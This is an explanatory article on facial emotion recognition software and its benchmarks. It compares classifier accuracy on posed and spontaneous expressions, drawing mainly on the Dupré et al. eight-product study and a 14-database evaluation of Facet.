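# Facial emotion recognition benchmarks: posed and spontaneous expressions, and what true positive rates show

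## What facial emotion classifiers do and how they are tested

A facial emotion classifier is software that takes an image or video of a face and outputs scores for a fixed list of emotions. For a short clip of someone smiling, it might return 0.9 for happiness and values close to zero for anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise. The task differs from face recognition, which identifies the person.

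Commercial classifiers include FaceReader, from VicarVision, and Affdex, from Affectiva, which grew out of research at the MIT Media Lab. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes advertising researchers who film people reacting to advertisements or products and combine the classifier outputs across the audience into a reaction curve. It also describes driver monitoring, where one system uses a single camera inside the car to track the driver's expression, head position and body movement and predict how ready the driver is to take over from the automation. Psychologists use classifiers too, for instance to check the face recordings they show to participants. *Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions* compares human judgements of one such collection with the output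 of Facet, a commercial classifier.

### From a video to a label

Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues divide a classifier's work into three steps in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (2020). The software first finds the face in the picture and follows it from frame to frame. It then locates landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows, and measures how they move. Finally, it assigns a label to the resulting configuration.

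*Meta-Analysis of the First Facial Expression Recognition Challenge* (2012) describes a deliberately simple system that Valstar, Mehu and colleagues built in 2011 as a reference point for a competition. An off-the-shelf detector draws a box around the face. The size of that box fluctuates by about 5% even when the face hardly moves, so the system also finds the two eyes, rotates the picture until the line between them is level, and rescales it until they are 100 pixels apart. It then crops the picture to a square and divides it into a ten-by-ten grid. In each cell, it compares every pixel with its neighbours and counts the patterns of lighter and darker pixels. These counts describe the texture of the face, including wrinkles and furrows, and serve the same purpose as landmark movements in other systems.

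Five yes-or-no detectors, one for each emotion in the competition, then run on every frame. The emotion detected in the most frames becomes the label for the whole video.

Designers train a detector on clips already labelled with emotions such as anger or fear, and an algorithm adjusts the detector until its outputs fit those labels. The classifier can therefore only return labels that its training clips carried. Newer systems replace the hand-designed texture counts with neural networks, which learn from the training images what to measure. Georgiou and colleagues trace that change to the years after 2013. Most of the systems they review still begin by detecting the face and aligning it using landmarks, which number from five to more than a hundred.

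A mistake in an early step carries through to later ones. If the detector misses the face, the software has nothing to classify. *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* reports such cases separately, as a drop-out rate, before assessing how often the labels were right.

### Basic Emotion Theory and action units

All eight products that Dupré and colleagues examined output the same six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The list comes from Basic Emotion Theory, which the psychologist Silvan Tomkins proposed and Paul Ekman developed. According to the theory, a small number of emotions each have a characteristic, largely universal facial expression. Its proponents draw on Charles Darwin, who argued in 1872 that facial movements are remnants of actions that once helped animals survive. Psychologists dispute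 how reliably an expression reveals what a person feels, and Dupré and colleagues call the evidence for a unique link between the two inconclusive.

To describe a characteristic expression, researchers need terms for facial movement that don't presuppose an emotion. In 1978, Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks any expression down into action units (AUs), the smallest facial movements that an observer can tell apart. For example, AU6 raises the cheeks, AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and AU9 wrinkles the nose. A trained coder watches a video and records which units occur and how strongly. The system names no emotions. According to the review *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, translating units into emotions requires a separate guide, and several exist.

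Basic Emotion Theory links the combination of AU6 and AU12 to happiness, AU9 and AU10 (a raised upper lip) to disgust, and AU4, AU7 and AU23 (lowered brow, tightened eyelids, tightened lips) to anger. An expression is prototypical to the extent that it matches the pattern for its emotion.

*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* estimated how much each of 20 action units contributed to correct identification of the emotion in a clip. The units that the theory assigns to an emotion contributed most. Together, the units accounted for 73% of the variation in correct identification for happiness and 70% for disgust, but only 38% for fear.

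The Facet scores show why some emotions are easier to recognize than others. AU12 scored high on happy faces and below zero on the faces of the other five emotions, so it is nearly enough on its own to identify happiness. AU4, the lowered brow, scored high on angry, sad and disgusted faces, so software that relied on it would confuse the three.

The theory appeals to engineers because it gives them a short list of labels and a visible pattern to look for under each one. Most early collections of face images used the same list. JAFFE, from 1997, consists of 213 photographs in which ten Japanese women pose the six emotions and a neutral face. Developers who train on such material get software with six outputs, and anyone comparing a new product with an old one has a reason to keep the same six. Valstar and colleagues say that such systems recognise prototypical expressions rather than emotions,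 and say they write "emotion recognition" for brevity.

### Posed, spontaneous and in-the-wild material

The faces used for training and testing come from quite different situations.

A posed expression is one a person makes on instruction, whether or not they feel the emotion. In BU-4DFE, a collection from Binghamton University, a psychologist asked each of 78 people to portray the six emotions one after another, building up each expression gradually. Each clip lasts about four seconds and begins and ends with a neutral face.

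A spontaneous expression is a response to a film, a task or a memory, made without instructions to show anything. For the UT-Dallas database, students at the University of Texas at Dallas watched a ten-minute video of film and television scenes chosen to provoke particular emotions. The researchers then extracted the moments in which a face seemed to show one of the six emotions. The students still sat in a laboratory, in good light and in front of a fixed camera, so the main difference from BU-4DFE is how the expressions came about.

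In-the-wild images are pictures or clips gathered from the web, films or daily life. In these images, the head may be turned, a hand may cover the mouth, and the light may be poor. AffectNet, a 2017 dataset, holds about a million face images from the web, and people labelled about 404,000 of them by hand.

"In the wild" describes where a picture comes from and "spontaneous" describes why the face moved, so an in-the-wild picture can show a posed expression. AFEW, an in-the-wild collection, consists of 957 clips from films, so it shows actors playing a part. A holiday snapshot on the web may well show a smile that the photographer asked for.

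### Benchmarks, labels and the true positive rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of images or clips, with a correct answer for each and a rule for scoring. Because the set is fixed, different developers can compare their results. The correct answer, called the ground-truth label, is the emotion the dataset records for that image or clip. Despite its name, the label may record only what the researchers asked the person to show, or what someone later thought the face expressed. In either case, the software's answer counts as correct if it matches the label.

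The most common score is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of clips labelled with a given emotion that the classifier assigns the same label. It is also called recall, sensitivity or hit rate.

Suppose a benchmark has ten clips, four labelled happiness and six labelled disgust. The software classifies three of the four happy clips as happiness and the fourth as surprise, so its true positive rate for happiness is 75%. It classifies three of the disgust clips correctly and the other three as anger, so its true positive rate for disgust is 50%. The rate for happiness depends only on the four happy clips, so it would still be 75% if the software had classified all six disgust clips as happiness.

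A single score for all ten clips can count each clip equally, which gives 60% here, or each emotion equally, which gives 62.5%. The gap is larger when one emotion is much more common than the others and the software is much better at recognizing it.

A score also needs to be compared with random guessing. A program that picks at random from six labels will be right about one time in six, so 40% on a six-emotion benchmark is poor but well above chance.

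### Why the problem once looked nearly solved

In March 2011 researchers held the first Facial Expression Recognition and Analysis challenge, known as FERA, in Santa Barbara, California. Until then, teams had mostly tested their systems on public collections, choosing their own clips and protocols, and had reported rates of 83% to 94% on the best-known collection. FERA gave every team the same task, using 289 video clips of trained actors portraying anger, fear, joy, relief or sadness while they spoke meaningless syllables or held a vowel. The teams trained their systems on 155 clips. A week before the deadline they received the other 134 without labels and sent their answers to the organisers for scoring. Each system's score was the average of its true positive rates for the five emotions.

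The winning team, from the University of California, Riverside, reached 83.8%. Random guessing gave 17%. The organisers' own simple system, which used the ten-by-ten grid, averaged 56% across emotions, with 89% for anger and 20% for fear.

The 84% result was often cited to show the field's progress. Valstar and colleagues noted that many already considered the classification of faces into the six basic emotions "largely solved". Dupré and colleagues cite the result as one reason people thought automatic recognition of basic emotions might soon be solved. Later tests of commercial products on posed photographs supported this impression, with FaceReader scoring 89% and Facet 97%.

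In the 2011 challenge, three of the six actors in the test clips had also appeared in the training clips. The winning system scored 96.2% on those three actors and 75.2% on the others. Organisers at the University of Nottingham therefore wrote, on the page *FERA2011 Challenge*, that the problem appeared solved for people whom the system already had on record. That does not cover most uses of the software, which involve strangers.

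In a second contest at the same event, teams had to identify the action units in each frame. The best team scored 0.62 on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. A program that marked every unit as present in every frame would have scored 0.51. The two contests measured different things, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that a system could pick the right one of five emotions for an actor's clip without accurately detecting which parts of the face had moved.

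Every clip was acted, and the organisers listed spontaneous expressions among the remaining difficulties. The studies of commercial software that Dupré and colleagues reviewed nine years later also left out spontaneous expressions. Dupré and colleagues ran eight commercial classifiers, using the same version of each throughout, on posed expressions from BU-4DFE and spontaneous ones from UT-Dallas. Most of the classifiers did worse on the spontaneous expressions.

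## Eight commercial classifiers tested on BU-4DFE and UT-Dallas

The test by Dupré and colleagues, published in April 2020, covered 937 clips, 467 of them posed and 470 spontaneous. Fourteen people labelled the same clips. Four days later, Küster, Krumhuber and colleagues published *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research*, which shares two authors with the test. They found only a few direct comparisons of commercial classifiers for buyers to consult, although a single system often costs a four- or five-figure sum.

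The researchers expected the software to do better on posed clips than on spontaneous ones, and to do worse than people on the spontaneous ones. They also expected software and people to make similar mistakes mainly on posed clips, because developers have mostly trained their software on posed faces. They had no specific funding for the work. They thanked seven companies for agreeing to the publication of the results, but Emotient, which Apple had bought by then, isn't among them.

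### The two sets of clips

The researchers picked the two databases from a review of 22 collections of moving facial expressions. Both show the head from the front at close range, in colour and at 25 frames per second.

BU-4DFE contains moving three-dimensional face scans and follows an earlier Binghamton collection of still ones. According to *AffectiveTDA* (2021), which uses the same database, three cameras recorded each person, two capturing the shape of the face and one its surface. Because each performance starts from a neutral face and returns to it, much of every clip shows little emotion. The full database has 101 people and 606 sequences. Dupré and colleagues used 78 people, mostly students and staff aged 18 to 45, and give no reason for the difference. Seventy-eight people acting six emotions would make 468 clips, but one was missing.

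UT-Dallas is larger, with 961 labelled clips of 292 students aged 18 to 25. The researchers used the first of its two parts to get a set about as big as the posed one. The emotions in it are very unevenly represented, because the clips show only the expressions that the film scenes prompted in the students.

| Emotion | Posed clips (BU-4DFE) | Spontaneous clips (UT-Dallas) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 78 | 3 |
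| Disgust | 78 | 119 |
| Fear | 78 | 13 |
| Happiness | 78 | 196 |
| Sadness | 78 | 38 |
| Surprise | 77 | 101 |
| Total | 467 | 470 |

Happiness makes up 42% of the spontaneous clips, so it strongly affects any score that counts every clip equally. The people who built the database labelled each of these clips using their own judgement.

The two sets also differ in ways that have little to do with posing. The UT-Dallas pictures have less than a quarter as many pixels as the BU-4DFE ones, though the researchers considered both resolutions good enough for the software. The spontaneous clips are longer, about six seconds against four, and some start or stop in the middle of an expression. A spontaneous clip can also contain more than one kind of expression but have only one label. In a Dublin City University press release about the study, *New Artificial Intelligence research from Dr Damien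 Dupré*, Dupré said that systems built on six emotions "do not cope well with blended emotions".

### The human observers

The 14 observers, ten of them women, had a mean age of 24 and came from the academic community in Germany, Turkey and the UK. They worked online, and each saw all 937 clips in a different random order, with the file names scrambled to hide the answer. In this forced-choice task, they had to pick one of seven labels for each clip: the six basic emotions or "no/other emotion".

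Observers could give a seventh answer, that they saw no clear emotion, which counted as wrong against the database's label. The software had no such option because the researchers scored only its outputs for the six emotions, so a classifier that detected no clear emotion still had a one-in-six chance of being right. This probably put the observers at only a small disadvantage, since Dupré and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding the extra option left the overall recognition rate unchanged.

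The observers also rated how genuine each expression looked, from 1 (very posed) to 7 (very genuine). They were told that a genuine expression is one where the person truly feels the emotion. The posed clips averaged 3.42 and the spontaneous ones 4.6, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 for each. Some posed expressions evidently looked more genuine than some spontaneous ones. A random rating of a spontaneous clip would be higher than a random rating of a posed clip only about two times in three.

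The researchers took the difference as confirmation that BU-4DFE contains posed expressions and UT-Dallas contains spontaneous ones. A second group of observers, in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, also rated UT-Dallas as more natural than BU-4DFE. Across all 14 databases, naturalness ratings averaged 3.69 for posed sets and 4.86 for spontaneous sets. These ratings support the broad contrast between the two kinds of clip, but they can't establish that the student in a given clip felt the emotion it is labeled with.

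### How the researchers got one answer from each product

All eight products return scores for each frame, but in different forms. To compare them, Dupré and colleagues converted the outputs to a common probability scale and then applied the same rule to every clip.

For each frame and each emotion, the rule converts the probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). It adds each emotion's odds over all frames of the clip and divides each sum by the total for all six emotions. The emotion with the largest share is the software's answer.

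Odds rise steeply as the probability approaches 1. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, 0.9 gives 9, and 0.99 gives 99. A single frame at 0.99 therefore counts as much as 99 frames at 0.5, about the length of a BU-4DFE clip, so one very confident frame can decide the answer. The reference system in the 2011 FERA challenge instead gave every frame an equal vote.

Küster and colleagues point out that there is no established standard for combining frame-by-frame probabilities. Another reasonable rule might have changed some of the scores, so the results reflect both each product and the rule used.

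### The overall rates

The table gives the percentage of all 937 clips for which each product, in the version tested, returned the database's label. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of clips, shown in the third column.

| Product (company, version) | Rate | Correct clips out of 937 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facet (Emotient, 6.3) | 61.9% | 580 | 58.8–65.0% |
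| FaceReader (VicarVision, 7.0) | 57.3% | 537 | 54.1–60.5% |
| EmotionRecognition (Neurodata Lab, 1.0) | 56.8% | 532 | 53.6–60.0% |
| FaceAnalysis (Visage Technologies, 1.0) | 55.1% | 516 | 51.9–58.3% |
| Cognitive Services: Face (Microsoft, 1.0) | 52.6% | 493 | 49.4–55.8% |
| Affdex (Affectiva, 3.4.1) | 50.5% | 473 | 47.3–53.7% |
| EmotionalTracking (MorphCast, 1.0) | 48.6% | 455 | 45.4–51.8% |
| FaceVideo (CrowdEmotion, 1.0) | 48.4% | 453 | 45.1–51.6% |
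| Average of the eight | 53.9% | | 52.8–55.0% |
| Human observers | 72.5% | | 71.7–73.2% |

Dupré and colleagues call these figures true positive rates. Each is the share of all clips classified correctly, with posed and spontaneous clips pooled in nearly equal numbers.

Every product did far better than random guessing but worse than the observers. The order among the products is less certain. Facet's interval lies above those of the five lowest scorers but overlaps those of FaceReader and Neurodata Lab's product. The scores of MorphCast and CrowdEmotion differ by two clips.

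Products with similar scores didn't necessarily agree on individual clips. Fleiss' kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.58 among the 14 observers and 0.47 among the eight classifiers. A researcher who switched products could therefore expect different labels on many clips.

### Posed clips against spontaneous clips

The article's main text doesn't give separate rates for the posed and spontaneous clips. Dupré and colleagues put those rates, broken down by classifier and emotion, in two supplementary tables. They had already released the raw data in September 2019, so anyone can recompute the rates. In the main text, they report in words that the two best classifiers came close to the human observers on posed clips, and that most classifiers did worse on spontaneous clips, though still better than chance.

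The overall rates put some limits on the size of the drop. The numbers of posed and spontaneous clips are almost equal, so each product's overall rate lies about midway between its rates on the two. For example, if Facet had labelled 72% of the posed clips correctly, about the rate the observers reached over all the clips, it would have needed 52% on the spontaneous clips to reach its overall rate of 61.9%.

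The classifiers' confidence followed a less regular pattern than their accuracy. For four of the eight, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on spontaneous clips than on posed ones.

The researchers also compared which wrong labels the observers and the classifiers gave for each emotion and how often, for instance how many fear clips were labeled as surprise. The errors of people and software overlapped considerably for posed clips, but the correlations were much weaker for spontaneous clips. This matches the third prediction, and the researchers concluded that the software almost certainly does not extract emotional information from a face the way people do.

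The weaker match may come partly from the small number of clips. With three anger clips and thirteen fear clips, one or two answers can change the whole pattern of errors for that emotion, and this noise lowers a correlation even when two judges work alike. The posed set doesn't have this problem because it has 77 or 78 clips for every emotion. *Emotion Recognition*, a 2021 article by Dupré, mentions another of his studies, which found that accuracy differed by emotion. This is another reason to be careful when comparing sets with such different mixtures of emotions.

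### Earlier tests on posed photographs

The scores of 48% to 62% are well below the earlier 89% for FaceReader, from Lewinski, den Uyl and Butler, and 97% for Facet, from Stöckli and colleagues. Both teams used photographs of posed expressions. In Stöckli's test, Facet did better than the human judges, but Affdex reached only 73%. In *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader* (Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss, 2019), FaceReader 7, the version that Dupré and colleagues used, correctly classified 80% of a set of standardized expressions. It reached 57% in the eight-product test.

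Researchers usually used posed photographs because, according to *Automated facial coding software outperforms people in recognizing neutral faces as neutral*, they give more control over what participants see and help define what a given emotion means in the study. Such photographs are also easy for software to classify. According to Küster and colleagues, Stöckli's team calculated its rates on expressions at maximum intensity, so the software never had to classify the weak beginning and end of a movement.

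Facet's score had already dropped from 97% on this material to 63% on videos of people imitating facial expressions, which were still not spontaneous. CERT, the program Facet was developed from, fell from 89% on intense, stereotypical expressions to 21% on subtle moving ones, while human observers fell only from 88% to 79%.

Spontaneity therefore probably doesn't account for the whole drop from 97% to 62%. If Facet had repeated its 97% on the BU-4DFE clips, it would have got 453 of them right. That would leave only 127 of its 580 correct answers for the spontaneous clips, or 27%, when answering "happiness" every time would have scored 42% on those. It seems much more likely that the posed videos were harder for Facet than the posed photographs had been. *Confidence-Weighted Local Expression Predictions for Occlusion Handling in Expression Recognition* (2016) describes BU-4DFE's expressions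 as prototypical but weaker and more varied than those in CK+, another widely used posed collection.

Küster and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment, Stöckli's team also showed people emotionally charged pictures and ran Facet and Affdex on their spontaneous facial reactions. The software was barely better than chance at judging valence, or whether a reaction was pleasant or unpleasant. The experiment didn't test whether the software could identify which of the six emotions a face showed, which may be why Dupré and colleagues write that no earlier study had examined emotion recognition on spontaneous expressions.

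### Two explanations for the drop

Dupré and colleagues offer two reasons why most of the products did worse on the spontaneous clips. One is that spontaneous expressions vary more, match the patterns of Basic Emotion Theory less closely, and differ from posed ones in duration, intensity and symmetry. Software that looks for the standard patterns will therefore find them less often. The CERT results fit this explanation well, since the subtle expressions it failed on were the ones without the prototypical movements.

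The other reason Dupré and colleagues give is that most classifiers had learned from posed or acted faces, which tend to be intense and similar to one another. They suspect over-fitting, in which software adjusts so closely to its training examples that it does badly on anything different. They recommend more databases of spontaneous behaviour, both from the laboratory and from daily life, with information such as people's own reports of what they felt.

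The training explanation is harder to check, because the companies rarely disclose what data they trained their products on. The available information doesn't clearly match the ranking. Affectiva advertised the large amount of online video used to train Affdex, which came sixth of eight, though Küster and colleagues note that outsiders can't verify the claim. Facet came first. Wu, Butko and colleagues (2011), in *Action Unit Recognition Transfer Across Datasets*, write that the training data for its precursor, CERT, included a large set of spontaneous expressions. Without any adaptation, CERT beat a baseline system on the FERA clips, even though the baseline was trained only on FERA material.

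Wu and colleagues were detecting action units, though, and a program can learn to detect facial movements from spontaneous faces but still assign emotion labels by rules that suit posed ones. This could explain why CERT did well in 2011 and later failed on subtle expressions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train the same software once on posed faces and once on spontaneous ones, then test both versions on the same clips. Comparing eight finished products can't separate them, because each product has its own method and undisclosed data.

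### The researchers' caveats and the products since 2020

Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two datasets, one posed and one spontaneous. Any other difference between BU-4DFE and UT-Dallas, such as picture quality or clip length, could therefore be mistaken for a difference between posed and spontaneous expressions. They also acknowledge that the uneven numbers of emotions might by themselves have affected recognition. They respond that both sets were recorded under fairly controlled conditions, which rules out differences in lighting or head position but doesn't balance the emotions.

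Conditions in both sets are also more controlled than in most places where people would use the software. Every face looks straight ahead, with a steady head and a plain background, and the clips don't show the situation. The researchers call this a limitation because people read the same expression differently depending on the context.

The rates apply to the versions in the table, and the researchers warn that newer releases may do better or worse. Facet, the best scorer, was already off the market when the study came out, with only existing licences still supported.

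The 2020 figures are still in use. In 2025, a MorphCast web page titled *How Accurate Is Emotion AI* tells customers that the study "can be considered a certification of MorphCast accuracy in detecting emotions". MorphCast's product labelled 455 of the 937 clips correctly in that study and came seventh.

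## How posed and spontaneous expressions differ

The drop that Dupré and colleagues found could come from differences in the expressions or in how they were filmed. People move their faces differently when told to look angry than when something makes them angry. Laboratories also tend to film the two kinds of expression differently, since a person absorbed in a film or a task doesn't hold still for the camera. Two later studies help to separate these causes. One ran a single classifier on 14 databases, and the other recorded both posed and spontaneous expressions from the same people.

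### Voluntary and involuntary control of the face

Posed expressions are usually thought to look different because the brain produces them by a separate route. Vázquez, Ianni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Synchrony Links Sensorimotor Cortices in a Network for Facial Motor Control* that the evidence comes mainly from stroke patients. After a stroke in the middle cerebral artery, which damages areas on the outer side of the frontal lobe, patients move their faces unevenly on request but can still smile spontaneously. After a stroke in the anterior cerebral artery, which damages areas near the midline, patients can move their faces on request but struggle with emotional expressions.

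Adolphs (2026) writes in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* that primates have considerably more voluntary control over the lower facial muscles than the upper ones, and that the upper muscles are more active during genuine emotions. Someone posing a smile can easily pull up the corners of the lips (AU12) but may not contract the muscles that raise the cheeks and wrinkle the skin beside the eyes (AU6).

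Researchers have used AU6 to test whether a smile is sincere. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) examines web-collected images and counts a smile as posed if it combines AU12 with parted lips (AU25) but lacks AU6. However, Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025), in *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, cite growing evidence that people can deliberately produce the wrinkles beside the eyes that AU6 causes, so the rule will misclassify some posed smiles as spontaneous.

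Recordings from monkeys have cast doubt on the two-route model. *Neural Synchrony* reports that stimulating one face area of the macaque cortex at a time produced responses in all the others. In *Facial gestures are enacted through a cortical hierarchy*, Ianni, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) recorded single cells in four areas and found that every area took part in every type of gesture. Activity changed quickly in the outer areas and was slower and steadier near the midline.

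*How the brain creates facial expressions*, from Rockefeller University, lists the gestures as a threat, a friendly-looking smacking of the lips, and chewing. Chewing is voluntary, but it is very different from acting out anger for a camera, so the experiments provide little evidence about posing in people. They also don't overturn the stroke findings that a person can lose one kind of control and keep the other. To find out how much the visible movements differ, researchers have to measure faces.

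### Intensity, timing and symmetry

Straulino and colleagues taped small reflective markers to the lip corners and eyebrows of 45 people and tracked them with six infrared cameras, to within about 0.2 millimetres. To prompt spontaneous smiles, they showed some participants comedy scenes and others videos of people smiling. All participants then produced a happy expression three times while a standard photograph of a posed smile was on the screen. The posed smiles were wider and faster than the spontaneous ones, and the eyebrows ended up farther apart. The spontaneous smiles differed little between the two kinds of video.

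Posed smiles aren't always bigger, though. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions of Emotion*, review a dental study in which posed smiles were narrower than genuine ones and showed up to 30% less of the back teeth. The instructions may explain why the studies disagree, since Straulino's participants had a model smile in front of them. Across many emotions and databases, posed expressions are more often the stronger ones, and human raters in the 14-database paper also rated them as stronger.

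The best comparison of timing comes from a small database called DISFA+. In an earlier project, 27 people had watched emotional video clips. For *Extended DISFA Dataset*, Mavadati, Sanger and Mahoor brought nine of them back and had them imitate 42 facial actions, starting and ending each with a neutral face. They filmed at the same resolution and frame rate as before, and a certified coder scored the strength of 12 action units in every frame.

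Most movements were slower when spontaneous. The lip corners took an average of 0.8 seconds to reach their peak in spontaneous clips and 0.4 seconds in posed ones, and stayed there for 2.7 seconds compared with 1.4. A lowered brow took 2.3 seconds to fade when spontaneous and 0.6 when posed. Spontaneous smiles were also more likely than posed ones to rise and fall more than once. Posed movements lasted about 2.5 seconds, while several of the spontaneous ones lasted more than five. The raised upper eyelid (AU5), part of the pattern for fear, was an exception and faded faster when spontaneous.

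The sample is only nine people, and some of these averages come from just a few of them. Mavadati and colleagues compared each person's posed and spontaneous averages, correcting for the number of action units tested, and found the clearest difference in how long AU6, AU12, AU15 and AU25 stayed at their peak.

These differences can affect a classifier's score because one very confident frame can decide the answer under the rule that Dupré and colleagues used. A quick, strong pose is likely to produce such a frame, but a long, weak expression may never do so. A short clip may also cut off the long expression before its peak.

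Posed and spontaneous expressions differ consistently enough that software can often tell them apart. Jia and colleagues report that one early system correctly classified 93% of smiles using only the size and timing of their onset. Later systems reached about 92% on a database of 1,240 smiles from 400 people. On SASE-FE, a database covering six emotions, the reported rates were only 67% and 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Smiles are the easiest expression to pose and the most studied, so findings about them may not carry over to anger or fear.

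There is less evidence on symmetry. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which posed expressions began more often on the right side of the face and spontaneous ones on the left. The 14-database paper didn't measure asymmetry, so it doesn't estimate how asymmetry affects a classifier's score.

### Mixed signals

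Posed expressions also combine movements more predictably. In DISFA+, when the outer brows went up (AU2), the inner brows (AU1) also went up in 90% of posed frames and 71% of spontaneous ones. A raised upper eyelid came with raised or lowered brows, parted lips or a dropped jaw much more often in posed expressions. This is partly because the participants copied combinations from a list. Many posed databases use the same method, which helps explain why their clips look alike.

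Software that can detect individual facial movements can still have trouble recognizing them in combination. When AU12 occurs with AU15, which pulls the lip corners down, the corners angle slightly downwards, and the result doesn't look like either movement alone.

The most common mixed signal in spontaneous databases seems to be a smile when the intended emotion isn't happiness. In three of the five spontaneous sets in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, Facet often labelled surprise and fear clips as happiness, at rates between 50% and 91%. The researchers suggest that people were smiling in those clips. If so, Facet may have detected the smiles correctly but been scored as wrong, because the databases recorded the emotion the film or task was meant to produce.

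Posed expressions may also follow local conventions. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes a comparison of Dutch and Chinese participants in which posed expressions had more culture-specific features and spontaneous ones were more alike. A classifier trained on one country's poses would then learn some of that country's conventions.

### Fourteen databases and one classifier

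*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* reports a test of Facet on every clip with a basic-emotion label in 14 databases. The 3,812 clips, 1,624 posed and 2,188 spontaneous, showed 855 people. The researchers used the same Facet version and the same odds rule for combining frames as in the eight-product test.

Facet's answer matched the label for 70.3% of the posed clips and 44.5% of the spontaneous ones. The differences between individual databases were larger than this gap of almost 26 points.

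| Database | Type | Clips | Average length (seconds) | Head movement index | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADFES | Posed | 131 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 97% |
| CK | Posed | 309 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 97% |
| STOIC | Posed | 60 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 80% |
| BU-4DFE | Posed | 467 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 68% |
| MMI | Posed | 191 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 64% |
| UT-Dallas | Spontaneous | 961 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 58% |
| MPI | Posed | 80 | 4.3 | 17.6 | 55% |
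| D3D-FACS | Posed | 67 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 54% |
| DaFEx | Posed | 286 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 52% |
| FG-NET | Spontaneous | 324 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 43% |
| DISFA | Spontaneous | 243 | 26.9 | 10.0 | 35% |
| GEMEP | Posed | 50 | 2.3 | 29.5 | 34% |
| BINED | Spontaneous | 492 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 28% |
| DynEmo | Spontaneous | 151 | 98.9 | 32.5 | 26% |

The head movement index measures how much the head shifts position during a clip, and higher numbers mean more movement.

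Databases of posed expressions use different procedures, and their scores varied widely. Scores were highest on ADFES, CK and STOIC, in which people followed instructions to make a specific expression or move specific parts of the face. In GEMEP and DaFEx, actors performed emotional scenarios. Facet scored only 34% on GEMEP, lower than on three of the five spontaneous sets, though GEMEP supplied only 50 clips. A score on "posed expressions" is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer names the database.

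Facet's scores on BU-4DFE and UT-Dallas, the two datasets in the eight-product test, are only 10 points apart. BU-4DFE is about average in difficulty among the posed sets, while UT-Dallas is the easiest of the spontaneous sets by 15 points. UT-Dallas also contains 44% of all the spontaneous clips, which raises their average. In the other four spontaneous sets, Facet labelled only about a third of the clips correctly. The eight-product test therefore probably understates how much Facet's score would fall on spontaneous expressions in general.

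From the 68% for BU-4DFE, we can also estimate how much Facet's accuracy fell from posed to spontaneous clips in the eight-product test, a figure the main text left out. Both studies used the same 467 posed clips, and 68% of them is about 318. Facet got 580 clips right in the eight-product test. If it gave the same answers in both studies, it got about 262 of the 470 spontaneous clips right, or 56%, a drop of about 12 points.

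UT-Dallas may be easier because it includes only moments in which a face seemed to show one of the six emotions, and because many of those moments showed happiness, which Facet recognised best in the 14 databases. A DynEmo recording lasts 99 seconds on average but has only one label, so most of its frames may show no particular emotion.

### Prototypicality as a measured quantity

The researchers also measured how closely each clip matched the textbook pattern for its emotion. For each combination of action units that the Facial Action Coding System manual associates with an emotion, they added up Facet's confidence scores for the units, then multiplied the sum by 1 for a full pattern or 0.75 for a major variant. For example, if Facet gave AU6 a confidence of 25 and AU12 a confidence of 45, the full pattern for happiness would score 70, while a major variant with the same sum would score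 52.5.

Posed clips had an average prototypicality score of 50.8, compared with 34.3 for spontaneous clips. Scores varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of 38 and 35, so many spontaneous clips were more prototypical than many posed ones.

Prototypicality explained 26.1% of the variance in whether Facet classified a clip correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in prototypicality multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.9, which would raise a 50% chance of being correct to 74%.

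Posed clips were more prototypical than spontaneous ones by a little under half a standard deviation on average. As a rough estimate, if the spontaneous clips had been as prototypical on average as the posed ones, Facet's score on them would have risen from 44.5% to about 56%, closing a little under half of the gap. This assumes that prototypicality helps equally in both kinds of clip, which the researchers didn't test.

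Facet supplied both the action-unit scores and the emotion labels, so a bad view of the face would make both less accurate. This could make the link look stronger than it is. Scores from trained human coders would be independent of the software, but coding 3,812 videos by hand would take a very long time.

### Recording conditions as a confound

Spontaneous databases differ from posed ones in ways unrelated to emotion. On average, their clips were longer, the face took up less of the picture, and the head turned and moved more. All 14 databases came from laboratories, so footage from a shop or a car would probably differ from posed clips even more.

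The researchers tested whether these features predicted correct answers, using a model that gave each database its own baseline, and found that four did. Facet did worse when the head tilted to one side and when it shifted position (both coefficients were −0.53). It did better on longer clips (0.47) and slightly better when the head rotated more during the clip (0.18), perhaps because the rotation showed more of the face. The article gives identical coefficients, standard errors and test statistics for tilt and shifting position, so one of the two may be a copying error.

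Facet scored worst on the databases with the longest clips, which seems to conflict with the result for length. The separate baselines may explain this. They account for much of the difference between a database of half-second clips and one of 99-second clips, so the model compares clips under similar conditions. Among such clips, a longer one gives the software more frames in which to detect the expression.

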